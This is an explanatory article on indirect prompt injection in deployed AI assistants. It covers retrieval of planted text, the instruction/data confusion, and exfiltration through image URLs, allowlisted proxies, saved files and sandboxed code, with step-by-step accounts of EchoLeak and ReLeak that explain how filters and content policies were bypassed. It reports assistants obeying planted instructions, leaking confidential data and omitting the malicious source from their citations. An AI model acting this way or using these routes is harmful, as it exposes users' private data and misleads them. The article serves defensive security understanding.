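# How deployed AI assistants leak data and give manipulated answers through their interfaces and retrieval systems

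## The parts of a deployed assistant and where outsiders can reach them

An AI assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT or Gemini consists of a large language model and the software around it: search, links to email and file storage, stored memories, tools that fetch web pages or run code, and a window that displays the answer. The model itself only takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. The surrounding software opens mailboxes, recalls earlier conversations and sends messages. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can reach the assistant through this software. Someone with no account or password can write an email or web page that leads an assistant to reveal its user's confidential data or give the user bad advice.

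### One request, from typing to display

Suppose an employee types "summarise this week's mail about the budget". The request is harmless, and the employee does nothing careless at any point.

The product's developer writes the assistant's system instructions, which describe its job and limits in plain language. The software puts them before everything else the model reads. Outsiders normally cannot edit them, but they are text like everything that follows, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, catalogues attacks that override or extract such instructions.

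The model wasn't trained on the employee's mail, so the assistant has to retrieve it. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software searches for documents relevant to a request and adds them to the model's input. Microsoft calls this step "grounding" in Copilot, which performs it by querying Microsoft Graph, the service through which it reaches a customer's emails, chats and documents. Connectors, which let an assistant read or act in another account, extend the search to those accounts. According to Microsoft's support pages, Copilot may also draw on meetings, business apps, attached files and the public web.

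Many people can write into those places. Colleagues edit shared files, anyone can publish a web page, and anyone who knows the employee's address can send an email. Microsoft stresses that Copilot reads only what the signed-in user may read. This protects against an assistant opening the chief executive's files for a trainee, but it doesn't keep out a stranger's email, because the employee may read that email and the check doesn't cover who wrote it. The search itself is still an obstacle for outsiders. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that planted text has no effect until a search retrieves it.

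The assistant then adds the search results to the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context also includes the system instructions, the request and any earlier conversation. The finance director's figures and a stranger's email may be only a few lines apart in it.

From the context, the model generates text that includes the summary and may include a command, such as one to run another search. According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot processes the model's response before the employee sees it. This processing includes further calls to Microsoft Graph, security and privacy reviews, and generating commands for the app. So mailbox material can enter both before and after the model's first reply.

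The assistant's commands go to tools, which carry text in both directions. A tool that opens a web page brings back whatever the page's owner wrote, and the assistant adds that text to the context for the next round. The tool also sends the site a request, and the site can record what the request contained. A search query or page visit can therefore carry information to an outsider just as an email can, even though its purpose is to retrieve text. An assistant summarising budget mail may need none of these tools but may well have them anyway.

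Copilot stores the exchange in the employee's chat history. Many assistants also keep a memory of facts and preferences that they add to later contexts, so text that gets into memory on Monday can affect an answer on Friday. The display can show links and pictures as well as text. The employee may click a link, and their device may fetch a picture from another site without a click, which sends a request to that site.

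A flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant, followed almost exactly this path. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks such cases, recorded it in January 2026. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one untrusted message led the assistant to submit material from dozens of other emails, including legal and medical ones, to a form an outsider controlled. The display allowed images from a large shared web domain where outsiders could also collect data. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and fixed the flaw.

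### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The attack uses text that makes a model follow someone's instructions against the intent of its operator or user. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, followed an order inside a sentence instead of translating the sentence. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's entry into a database command and the database runs part of the entry.

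Databases prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never runs the entry, whatever it contains. Willison hoped language models could have a similar separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but admitted having no idea how feasible that was. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

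In the GPT-3 examples, the person typing was also the attacker. NIST calls it "direct prompt injection" when the main user supplies the overriding instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own content rules, but NIST classes jailbreaks as direct attacks. The distinction matters because a developer who thinks prompt injection means getting a chatbot to give rude answers may decide that preventing it is not their responsibility.

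*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic paper on indirect prompt injection. It describes several ways to deliver planted text: leaving it on a page that a search will find, sending it by email, or tricking users into pasting it themselves. The researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with search, email, an address book and a memory, and fed it prepared content so that these tests touched no real system. They also tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, through a browser sidebar that could read the page the user had open.

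Bing Chat followed the planted instructions, and often kept following them for the rest of the conversation. Its filter ended the chat when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but didn't catch such prompts when they arrived in a page. The evidence is transcripts and screenshots, which show that the attack was possible but not how often it would have worked. In a test on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, planted text was much less effective when it was inside a larger program.

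### Why the model can't reliably tell instructions from data

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nobody has built the two slots that Willison wanted. A database distinguishes the commands it executes from the values it stores, whereas a language model has only a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from which it predicts the next one. David C therefore prefers to compare an assistant to a "confused deputy", a program with broad privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using them. For example, a stranger who can't open the employee's mailbox can exploit the assistant's access to it. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, says the possible results include exfiltration, which means moving confidential data to a place an outsider can read,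 and unintended actions under the user's credentials.

Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that mark it as the user's words, a tool's output and so on, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how models represent these tags internally. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags.

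Ye and colleagues then tagged real user messages as tool output. If the tags governed the model's internal state, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four models, it assigned the "user" role an average probability of 76 to 88 percent and "tool" never more than 20 percent, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. The measure also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, success rose from 2 percent when the planted command scored lowest for the "user" role to 70 percent when it scored highest. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work.

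Models resist many of these attacks. In another experiment from the same paper, plain injections hidden in a web page worked in at most 2 percent of attempts on every model except one, where the figure was 26 percent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT pass on secrets fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. The reason for the resistance is disputed. A model that recognised where text came from would ignore orders in a web page however an attacker phrased them, but Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on what past attacks looked like, and so miss attacks that look different. Their results fit this reading, since success rates on the same models rose sharply once they changed the style of the planted text.

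Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it can't, at least inside the model. Part of their argument concerns an ideal detector that sees the model's internal representation of some text and has to say whether the text came from a trusted source. If both kinds of text are equally common, its error rate is

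$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Even at a TV of 0.98 the best possible detector gets one case in a hundred wrong. For single words the overlap is plain, since "the" has the same starting representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where each word's representation also reflects its neighbours, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. They add a separate argument about training: a finite set of examples can't guarantee the same behaviour across the endless ways of encoding the same content.

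The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. It also applies only to decisions made by the model. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude designs in which something else decides, such as a separate policy program that authorises each use of a tool. Markers and warnings inside the context are no substitute for that kind of external control. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering that falls short of a hard security boundary. Vendors have become fairly open about this limitation. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

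### Stolen data and bad advice

An injected instruction can harm the employee with the budget question in two ways. It can expose the figures to a stranger, which is a loss of confidentiality, or it can lead the employee to act on a summary that contains a wrong figure or omits an inconvenient message. NIST calls the first a privacy compromise and the second an integrity violation, and has a third category for attacks that stop a system from working. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the first two on Bing Chat, which coaxed a user into revealing a name in one test and gave false summaries of search results in another.

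*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the standard account of the conditions necessary for data theft: the assistant must have access to private data, read untrusted content, and be able to communicate with the outside. If any one is missing, an injected instruction can't steal anything. OpenAI uses a similar pair of concepts, a "source" through which an attacker influences the system and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Neither scheme is meant to cover every leak. For example, someone who watches an assistant's network traffic doesn't need to plant any text.

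An assistant that reads email meets two of Willison's conditions at once, because the same mailbox holds private messages and messages from strangers. Removing either would make the assistant useless for email, so the remaining option is to block the routes by which data can leave. Willison observed in June 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the dozen or more cases on record, usually in this way.

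That kind of repair does little to prevent bad advice, which requires only that the assistant read untrusted content, not that anyone steal data. The false answer reaches the user through the ordinary display, so there is no suspicious transmission to block. The people who attempt this aren't always criminals. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that tried to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The count doesn't show how many of these attempts changed a recommendation.

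### Clicks, identifiers and scores

Published reports of these flaws use some terms from older software security. A zero-click attack requires no action by the victim on the malicious item, and a one-click attack requires only that the victim open one link. "Zero-click" can be slightly misleading for assistants, because the victim never has to open the stranger's email but usually has to ask the assistant something before it opens the email for them.

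The best-known case, EchoLeak, worked this way. An email to a Microsoft 365 Copilot user could cause a data leak when the user later asked an unrelated question. Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI security products, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The fix was out by that June, when Willison (2025) published *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

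EchoLeak is also labeled CVE-2025-32711. A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability, so everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. Having a CVE doesn't mean that an independent party has reproduced the attack. Severity is rated separately using CVSS, a standard formula that scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The factors include how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether a victim has to do anything, and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A zero-click flaw therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical one that needs a click. The formula doesn't count how many attackers have used the flaw, so a vulnerability can score 9 even if it has only been exploited in a researcher's test account.

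## How planted text is retrieved and treated as an instruction

A stranger's email doesn't affect an assistant's answer unless it is retrieved from the mailbox. The mailbox may hold thousands of messages, and a search engine picks only a handful of passages to put in the context for each answer. Much of what an outsider can do therefore depends on how the search engine measures relevance.

### From a mailbox to a few passages

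Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into pieces. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers, gives a default of 800 tokens per piece, with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbours. An embedding model, a separate neural network from the one that writes the answer, then converts each piece into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedding model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores these vectors in an index. Microsoft maintains a vector index for Copilot, which it says includes the user's mailbox, alongside a conventional keyword index.

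Vectors can match texts that have no words in common. In an example from OpenAI, the question is "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65 percent on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the highest word overlap of the three candidates but scores only 28 percent.

When the employee types a request, the embedding model converts that into a vector too. The software compares it with the stored pieces and adds the k most similar ones to the context. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

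$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here q is the vector of the request and d is the vector of a piece. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by the vectors' lengths ensures that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

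Suppose vectors had just two entries, one for how much a text concerns money and one for how much it concerns dates. In real embeddings, individual entries have no such clear meaning. The employee asks when the budget is due. Their question has the vector (4, 3), and k is 2.

| Document | Vector | Similarity | Enters the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director's memo on the budget deadline | (3, 4) | 24/25 = 0.96 | Yes |
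| Outside supplier's newsletter on budgeting | (1, 0) | 4/5 = 0.80 | Yes |
| Canteen's notice of its holiday closing dates | (0, 1) | 3/5 = 0.60 | No |

The system retrieves the supplier's newsletter ahead of a colleague's notice because the newsletter's text is closer to the question. The scoring formula doesn't account for who wrote a document, so each text would get the same score if the supplier had sent the memo and the finance director had sent the newsletter.

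Commercial products add further steps. OpenAI's file search rewrites the request, breaks a complicated one into several searches, runs a keyword search alongside the vector search and then reranks the results. Microsoft also ranks by signals about the user and the people they work closely with. That might push a stranger's email down the list, although Microsoft describes it as a way to improve relevance, not as a defence. Developers on OpenAI's service can filter documents by attributes such as date or region before the search starts. They could presumably filter by origin too, but the filter is optional and someone would have to label the documents first.

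### Two conditions

An indirect injection works only if the search retrieves the planted text in response to a request that someone would naturally make, and the model then acts on it. The same text must meet both conditions, which is difficult for the attacker because a passage that contains only instructions for a language model scores badly against questions about subjects such as budgets or travel expenses.

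Many earlier tests assumed that the planted text would be retrieved. Chang and colleagues report that researchers usually put the text in the latest email and had the user ask for that email, built a collection with only one malicious text, or required the user's question to contain special trigger words. These setups are reasonable for testing what a model does with hostile text, but they don't show how often the model would come across that text in a real mailbox.

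The "latest email" arrangement is more realistic than it looks, though, because people do ask assistants what came in this morning. Such a request selects messages by date, regardless of subject. A request to summarize recent mail triggered the Superhuman AI flaw. Retrieval is an obstacle for an attacker mainly when the user asks about a particular subject.

### Testing both together

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang and colleagues tested the whole sequence, starting with the search alone. They used 11 public collections that researchers use to compare search engines, covering subjects such as finance, medicine and general web questions. For each of 100 queries per collection, they planted one document and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. The simulated attacker couldn't read the collection but could submit text to the embedding model and see the resulting vectors.

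Plain injection text never reached the top five results in any of the 11 collections. Text that the researchers constructed to be retrieved reached the top five almost every time in seven of them, and typically more than 80 percent of the time in harder collections such as MS MARCO, a set of 8.8 million web passages. On the finance collection, it was retrieved almost every time with all eight embedding models tested, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI. The computing cost was as low as 21 cents per query.

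The size of a collection made no clear difference. A fact-checking collection with 5.4 million documents gave as little protection as a medical one with 36,000. The attack's success depended more on how closely the genuine documents matched the query. To enter the top five, a planted document has to match the query better than the genuine document in fifth place. On MS MARCO, that genuine document's similarity to the query was about 0.82 where the attack failed and about 0.75 where it succeeded. So a question that dozens of emails already answer well is harder to hijack than one that few emails address.

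Text constructed for one embedding model often did poorly on a model of a different design, with a success rate of only 10 percent in one pairing. Chang and colleagues suspect that a successful attacker needs to know something about the target's embedding model, or make a good guess.

They then added a language model to make a simple RAG system. The planted document contained an instruction to answer every question with the same word, and most of the 11 open models they tried did so nearly every time. Versions trained to follow instructions were generally more susceptible, and larger models were no safer.

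The agent tests used public staff email from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. The researchers took one employee's mailbox, had a language model write ten questions that the employee might often ask, and planted one email for each question. The agent could search the mail, send messages, read the contact list and run code. It ran on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024. The table gives success rates for the version of the planted email that scored highest on similarity. The search retrieved that version in at least 98 percent of cases in every row.

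| What the planted email was meant to achieve | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give the attacker's answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Pass on the planted instructions in an email | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run the attacker's code (one agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run the attacker's code (several agents) | 80% | 36% |

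The retrieval rate barely varied, but attack success ranged from 2 to 98 percent, so retrieving the planted text does not guarantee that an attack works. GPT-4o mostly refused to run suspicious code but readily sent emails, which is a normal task for an email assistant. Neither of the two models ranked consistently above the other across the tasks.

The paper's headline result, 80 percent, comes from a system in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialist agents. In that test, the code copied private login keys off the computer. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs code receives the program from a trusted agent and never sees the email it came from or the employee's request. That is plausible, but they also adapted the planted instructions for this system, so the change of system alone doesn't explain the jump from 2 percent.

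The paper also compares these results with the older method of placing the text straight into the context, which skips the retrieval step. That method had higher success rates in some tests, but for GPT-4o-mini running code it succeeded 4 percent of the time, while another version of the full attack reached 26 percent. What the attacker adds to get a text retrieved can also change how a model reacts to it, so multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by the rate at which models follow planted instructions in another doesn't give the overall risk.

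### Keyword search, rerankers and repeated searches

Chang and colleagues did not test a deployed product. Their search used vectors alone, without the keyword search and reranking that OpenAI describes for its own service. They acknowledge that these two steps could weaken the attack.

A reranker is a slower model that reads the request together with each shortlisted passage and reorders the list. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that adding a reranker cut the success rate of plain prompt injection from 67 percent to between 2 and 5 percent, but they then devised attacks that got past it.

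Results for product search are more mixed. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven published attacks through a complete pipeline of search, reranker and answering model. The attacks altered a product's description so that the assistant would recommend it. When the researchers altered products from the bottom of the original shortlist of ten, about a fifth of them dropped out at the search stage. Losses at that stage were highest for attacks that simply told the model to disregard its task, with 41 percent of the altered descriptions dropping out. These attacks succeeded about 15 percent of the time overall, compared with 43.5 percent when the researchers gave the description directly to the model. Three attacks that used computer-optimised strings of tokens succeeded about 2 percent of the time or less, but they had barely worked even when given directly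 to the model. The most successful attack did better with the search stage included, rising from 49.5 to 53.5 percent, because its text stayed close to what the shopper had asked for.

One small open model, Qwen3-8B, did both the reranking and the answering in these tests. Yin and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to attack, so the percentages may be quite different in other systems. The direction of the results still makes sense given the similarity formula, because a search stage filters out text that has drifted from the query and promotes text that matches it, whatever else the text contains.

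*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval alone, using 623 queries on science and nutrition and adding five documents matched to each query. With a modern embedding model, at least one of the five reached the top ten results for every query. When an injected instruction was appended to the documents, that rate stayed at 100 percent in the science collection and fell to 98.8 percent in the nutrition collection. So the instruction itself does little to get a document retrieved, but it need not lower its chances much if the rest of the document is relevant enough.

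All these attackers knew the question in advance, which a stranger writing to an employee normally doesn't. Sung and colleagues tested how much of the query an attacker has to guess, using 162 of the longer science queries and a search that combined keywords with an older vector method. Documents that matched only two words of the query, about a fifth of its meaningful vocabulary, reached the top ten results 39.5 percent of the time. With four matching words, the rate was 89.5 percent. An outsider who can guess the subject may therefore not need the exact wording, at least with five documents per query and collections of a few thousand documents.

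*SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that search repeatedly, points out that each search gives planted text another chance to enter. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each search had an independent 5 percent chance of retrieving a planted document, ten searches would have about a 40 percent chance of retrieving it at least once.

### Why permission checks don't prevent this

In the toy example, Copilot's check on what the signed-in user may read would have blocked a confidential salary file. It would still have let through both retrieved documents, the memo and the newsletter, because the employee is allowed to read them.

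The supplier needs no access to the memo, because the assistant reads both the newsletter and the memo with the employee's access rights and puts them into one context. If the newsletter contains an instruction to do something with the memo's figures, the assistant already has them in that context.

Stricter permissions still help, since an injected instruction can reach only what the victim can reach. Microsoft advises customers to restrict access to files that are shared too widely. But people must keep access to the documents they need for their jobs, which for a finance director are the sensitive ones.

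Protecting them would require a rule based on who wrote each text. David C describes one, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text has its privileges reduced to that party's. An assistant that had read the supplier's newsletter would then lose access to the memo for the rest of the task. This rule is simple, but it also blocks legitimate work. An employee who wants to know whether a supplier's quote fits the budget needs the assistant to read both. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the Copilot flaw, recommends access control based on provenance, meaning where a text came from. Both approaches require the system to record each passage's origin and keep that record until it decides on an action. The agent that ran code in the Enron test had no such information.

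### Is "LLM scope violation" a new kind of flaw?

Aim Security, whose research arm discovered EchoLeak, coined the term "LLM scope violation" for this problem. In the company's report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) uses it for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia argues that an email from outside the organisation shouldn't be able to refer to data from inside it, and considers such a violation a breach of least privilege, the security principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

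Ravia writes that indirect prompt injection is the best classification for the flaw, but argues that this category is too broad to build defences on. Ravia compares it with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once security engineers had a separate name for overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they could develop a protection designed for that region.

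Willison wrote that the pattern wasn't new and didn't particularly warrant its own term. On this view, it follows from the weakness behind all prompt injection, which is that models don't separate text by its source. In their academic case study, Reddy and Gujral don't introduce a new class either, and describe EchoLeak in ordinary security terms as privilege escalation across trust boundaries. Aim also had a commercial reason to prefer a new name, since its report advertises guardrails that the company developed against scope violations.

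The term is narrower than "prompt injection". An email that leads an assistant to misreport the email's own contents is an injection, but it touches no one else's data and so violates no scope. Someone auditing an assistant will learn more by asking which outside texts can end up next to which private data than by asking whether the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection, since it nearly always is.

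The definition is weaker as a basis for a defence. Hardware and compilers track where the stack is in memory, so a program can check whether something has overwritten a protected location. As David C explains, the model enforces no comparable boundary within its context. The definition also depends on the user's consent, which is seldom explicit. A supplier may write "please confirm the approved amount", and an employee may well want the assistant to look up that amount and draft a reply. This has the same structure as an attack, because an untrusted email asks for something that is answered from internal data. It is acceptable only because the employee wants it, and neither the similarity score nor the permission check reflects what the employee wants. Willison has the stronger argument about novelty. The problem is the old failure to separate trusted from untrusted input, and the new term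 is a convenient label for cases where private data is accessible.

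## How data leaves through images, links, files and code

When a model follows an instruction planted in an email, the employee's budget figures are still in the assistant's context, where the attacker can't see them. Some part of the product has to send them somewhere the attacker can read them. In most published cases, that part was doing a routine job, such as displaying an image or saving a document.

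### How showing a picture sends data

Assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to indicate bold type, headings, links and images. The chat interface converts this into a web page. Markdown includes an image only as an address, so the user's browser has to request the picture from the site at that address. It does so as soon as the answer appears, as it would for the photographs in a news story.

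A web address can include text after the site's name, which normally identifies the page or file the visitor wants. The site receives this text even if no such file exists, and its owner can log it. If a planted instruction leads the model to write an image address that ends in the budget total, the browser sends the total to the site's owner when it tries to load the image. The employee may notice a broken image, or nothing. Longer text can leak the same way, because the current standard for web requests recommends that software handle addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, enough for over a thousand words of English.

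The model only writes text here, and the employee's own browser makes the request, so the model needs no web tool or permission to send email. An assistant can therefore communicate with outsiders even if its developer gave it no way to go online and believes it can't.

A link can carry data in the same way but needs a click, so an image is more useful for a zero-click attack. Images are one of the common ways to steal data from chatbots, according to Willison's running log of such cases, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

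### What a list of permitted sites can stop

Browsers have a defence that is older than AI assistants. A web page can give the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which usually contains an allowlist of the only sites the browser may load content from. If an answer includes an image from a site that isn't on the list, the browser sends no request, so the text in the image's address never leaves the employee's computer. Nothing in a planted email can change how the browser applies the policy.

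The weakness is that the rule is about destinations. The browser doesn't look for confidential data in the address, and it has no way of knowing what a permitted site will do with a request. Suppose *A* is the set of sites on the allowlist, *F*(*A*) is the set of further places to which those sites will pass on what they receive, and *O* is the set of places an outsider can read. The policy prevents exfiltration only if

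$$\bigl(A \cup F(A)\bigr)\cap O=\varnothing$$

Outsiders must not be able to read data sent to any permitted site, or to any place that a permitted site passes it on to. The developer writes the list of permitted sites, *A*, and can check it line by line, but *F*(*A*) is much harder to check because it depends on every service running at every permitted address, including services that other teams add later. If one of those services will fetch any address it receives, *F*(*A*) is the whole public web, and the list stops only attackers who haven't found that service.

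Outsiders may also be able to read data sent to a permitted site, even if the site doesn't forward it. This has happened when outsiders could open accounts on the site, and when the owner let the domain name lapse and someone else registered it.

### EchoLeak, link by link

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim published the details on 11 June, once Microsoft had dealt with the flaw. This is coordinated disclosure, in which security researchers report a flaw privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. EchoLeak has a CVSS score of 9.3.

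The attack began with an email from outside the company. The researchers wrote it to cover several subjects that employees commonly ask about, so that the assistant could retrieve it in response to a range of ordinary questions.

Microsoft's classifier for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), its term for indirect prompt injection, was the first safeguard to fail. The classifier is meant to block injected instructions before the model reads them. Ravia reported that it let the email through because the email read like a message to its human recipient and didn't mention an AI system. Any filter that judges wording would have difficulty catching such an email, because colleagues routinely send each other instructions.

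The model then treated the email's text as an instruction and selected private information from elsewhere in the context. The system had no separate safeguard at this step.

The attack next had to get past the filters on Copilot's output. Copilot displayed links only if they led to approved internal destinations, and a similar filter removed images from elsewhere. But Markdown has more than one way to write a link or an image, and both filters recognised only the usual one. Because they had the same gap, the two filters gave little more protection against this attack than one would have, and the attack bypassed both.

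The browser's policy should still have blocked the image, but its allowlist covered many Microsoft addresses, including everything under the domain of Teams, the company's chat and meeting service. One service on that domain would contact other sites on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the researchers' server with the data still in the address.

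The published accounts differ on how that service worked. Willison, summarizing Ravia's report, describes it as an open redirect, which sends visitors on to whatever other address they supply. Reddy and Gujral call it a proxy, a service that fetches the other address itself. The proxy description fits the result better. When a site redirects a browser, the browser checks the new site against the policy too, so it would have refused to contact the researchers' server. A proxy makes the second request from its own computers, so the employee's browser cannot block it. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, the researchers also explored a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, before they settled on Teams.

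The planted text could also lead Copilot to omit the malicious email from its cited sources, so an employee who checked the sources of a strange answer would have found nothing wrong.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw put any data in Copilot's context at risk. Reddy and Gujral found no reports that anyone had used it outside tests.

The attack needed every one of these steps, so fixing any one would have stopped it. This helps a team that must fix a flaw quickly, but one fix can leave most of the steps usable. If Microsoft had closed only the gap in the output filters, an attacker who found another gap could still have used the Teams service. If it had fixed only the Teams service, attackers might have used other Microsoft services on the list instead.

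### ReLeak: three exits from one mailbox

On 3 December 2026, the same researchers announced three more zero-click chains that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). By then they worked for Cato Networks, which sells network and AI security products and had bought Aim Security in September 2025.

The Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) explains that all three chains began as EchoLeak had, with an email that the employee didn't have to open. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them, and the planted instructions again resembled legitimate requests. The chains differed in the route by which the data left.

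| Exit | CVE | Fixed in 2026 | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | Unconfirmed |
| File that Copilot saved | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | Unconfirmed |
| Code run in a sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 8.6 |

**Images.** Data left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in much the same way as it had left through Teams in the 2025 EchoLeak attack. Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, the employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request to an outside server. This use of Bing was already known. Antipov notes that SearchLeak, an attack that needed at least one click, had used a similar channel, and *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) covered a leak of this kind in June, some weeks before Cato's first report to Microsoft.

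**Files.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and store them in OneDrive or SharePoint. In the attack, it saved a file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's own background processing later followed the link, although nobody had opened the file and the employee's browser wasn't involved. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), which relays a report by the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that this happened between one and eight minutes after the chat ended in Cato's tests.

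Services that store files have ordinary reasons to follow links, such as building previews or scanning for malware. A Content Security Policy can't help here because it instructs the browser, and the request came from a server. The employer's network monitoring probably wouldn't have helped much, because the data travelled from Microsoft's computers to the attacker's without crossing the employer's network. The employee might have already closed the chat by then.

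**Code.** Copilot's code interpreter writes and runs Python programs to analyse data or draw charts. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a harmful program from affecting anything else. According to Microsoft's documentation, each session gets a fresh virtual machine, which the system destroys afterwards, and these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic." Cato's researchers nevertheless got code in the sandbox to send confidential data directly to an outside server, without using an image, link or relay.

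The same documentation describes real-time scanning of the code for malicious patterns, with suspicious activity ending the session and alerting a security team. The environment should have no network traffic, so any attempt to contact an outside server is suspicious and should have been easy for this second safeguard to detect. Destroying the virtual machine afterwards protects data left on it, but not data that a program has already sent.

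The interpreter also serves agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw also affected those agents.

### Scores, dates and what backs them

The sandbox flaw's CVSS score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6, possibly because the scorers changed their minds about whether the victim has to do anything. The CVSS formula gives exactly 7.4 if the victim must act and 8.6 if not, for an easy remote attack that needs no account, exposes a great deal of data beyond the flawed component and causes no other damage. Other combinations of ratings could produce the same scores, but whether the victim must act is a natural question for zero-click attacks that only work once the user asks something.

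Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's own rating for this flaw was "Critical". On the CVSS severity scale, however, its score of 8.6 is "High" and "Critical" starts at 9.0, so EchoLeak's 9.3 falls in a higher band. The other two ReLeak flaws can't be compared in this way. When Faisal wrote on 5 December, two of the three CVE records were still marked "reserved", meaning that the numbers had been set aside but the full records had not been published.

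Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Counting from those dates, Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox and 12 to 16 weeks to close the other two exits. It may have fixed the flaws in order of severity. Blocking traffic that the sandbox was never supposed to allow may also have been easier than changing Bing's image fetching or the processing of stored files, which both have legitimate uses for customers. EchoLeak took about five months from report to publication.

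Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Faisal reports that, in its advisory, Microsoft asks them to take no action. Pixel Magazine gives the same three fix dates as Faisal, and Punto Informatico, which also relays BleepingComputer, gives a matching range. This agreement makes copying errors less likely but adds little independent confirmation, because the technical account in all of them comes originally from Cato, as does the statement that there are no known victims.

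### The same fault in other products

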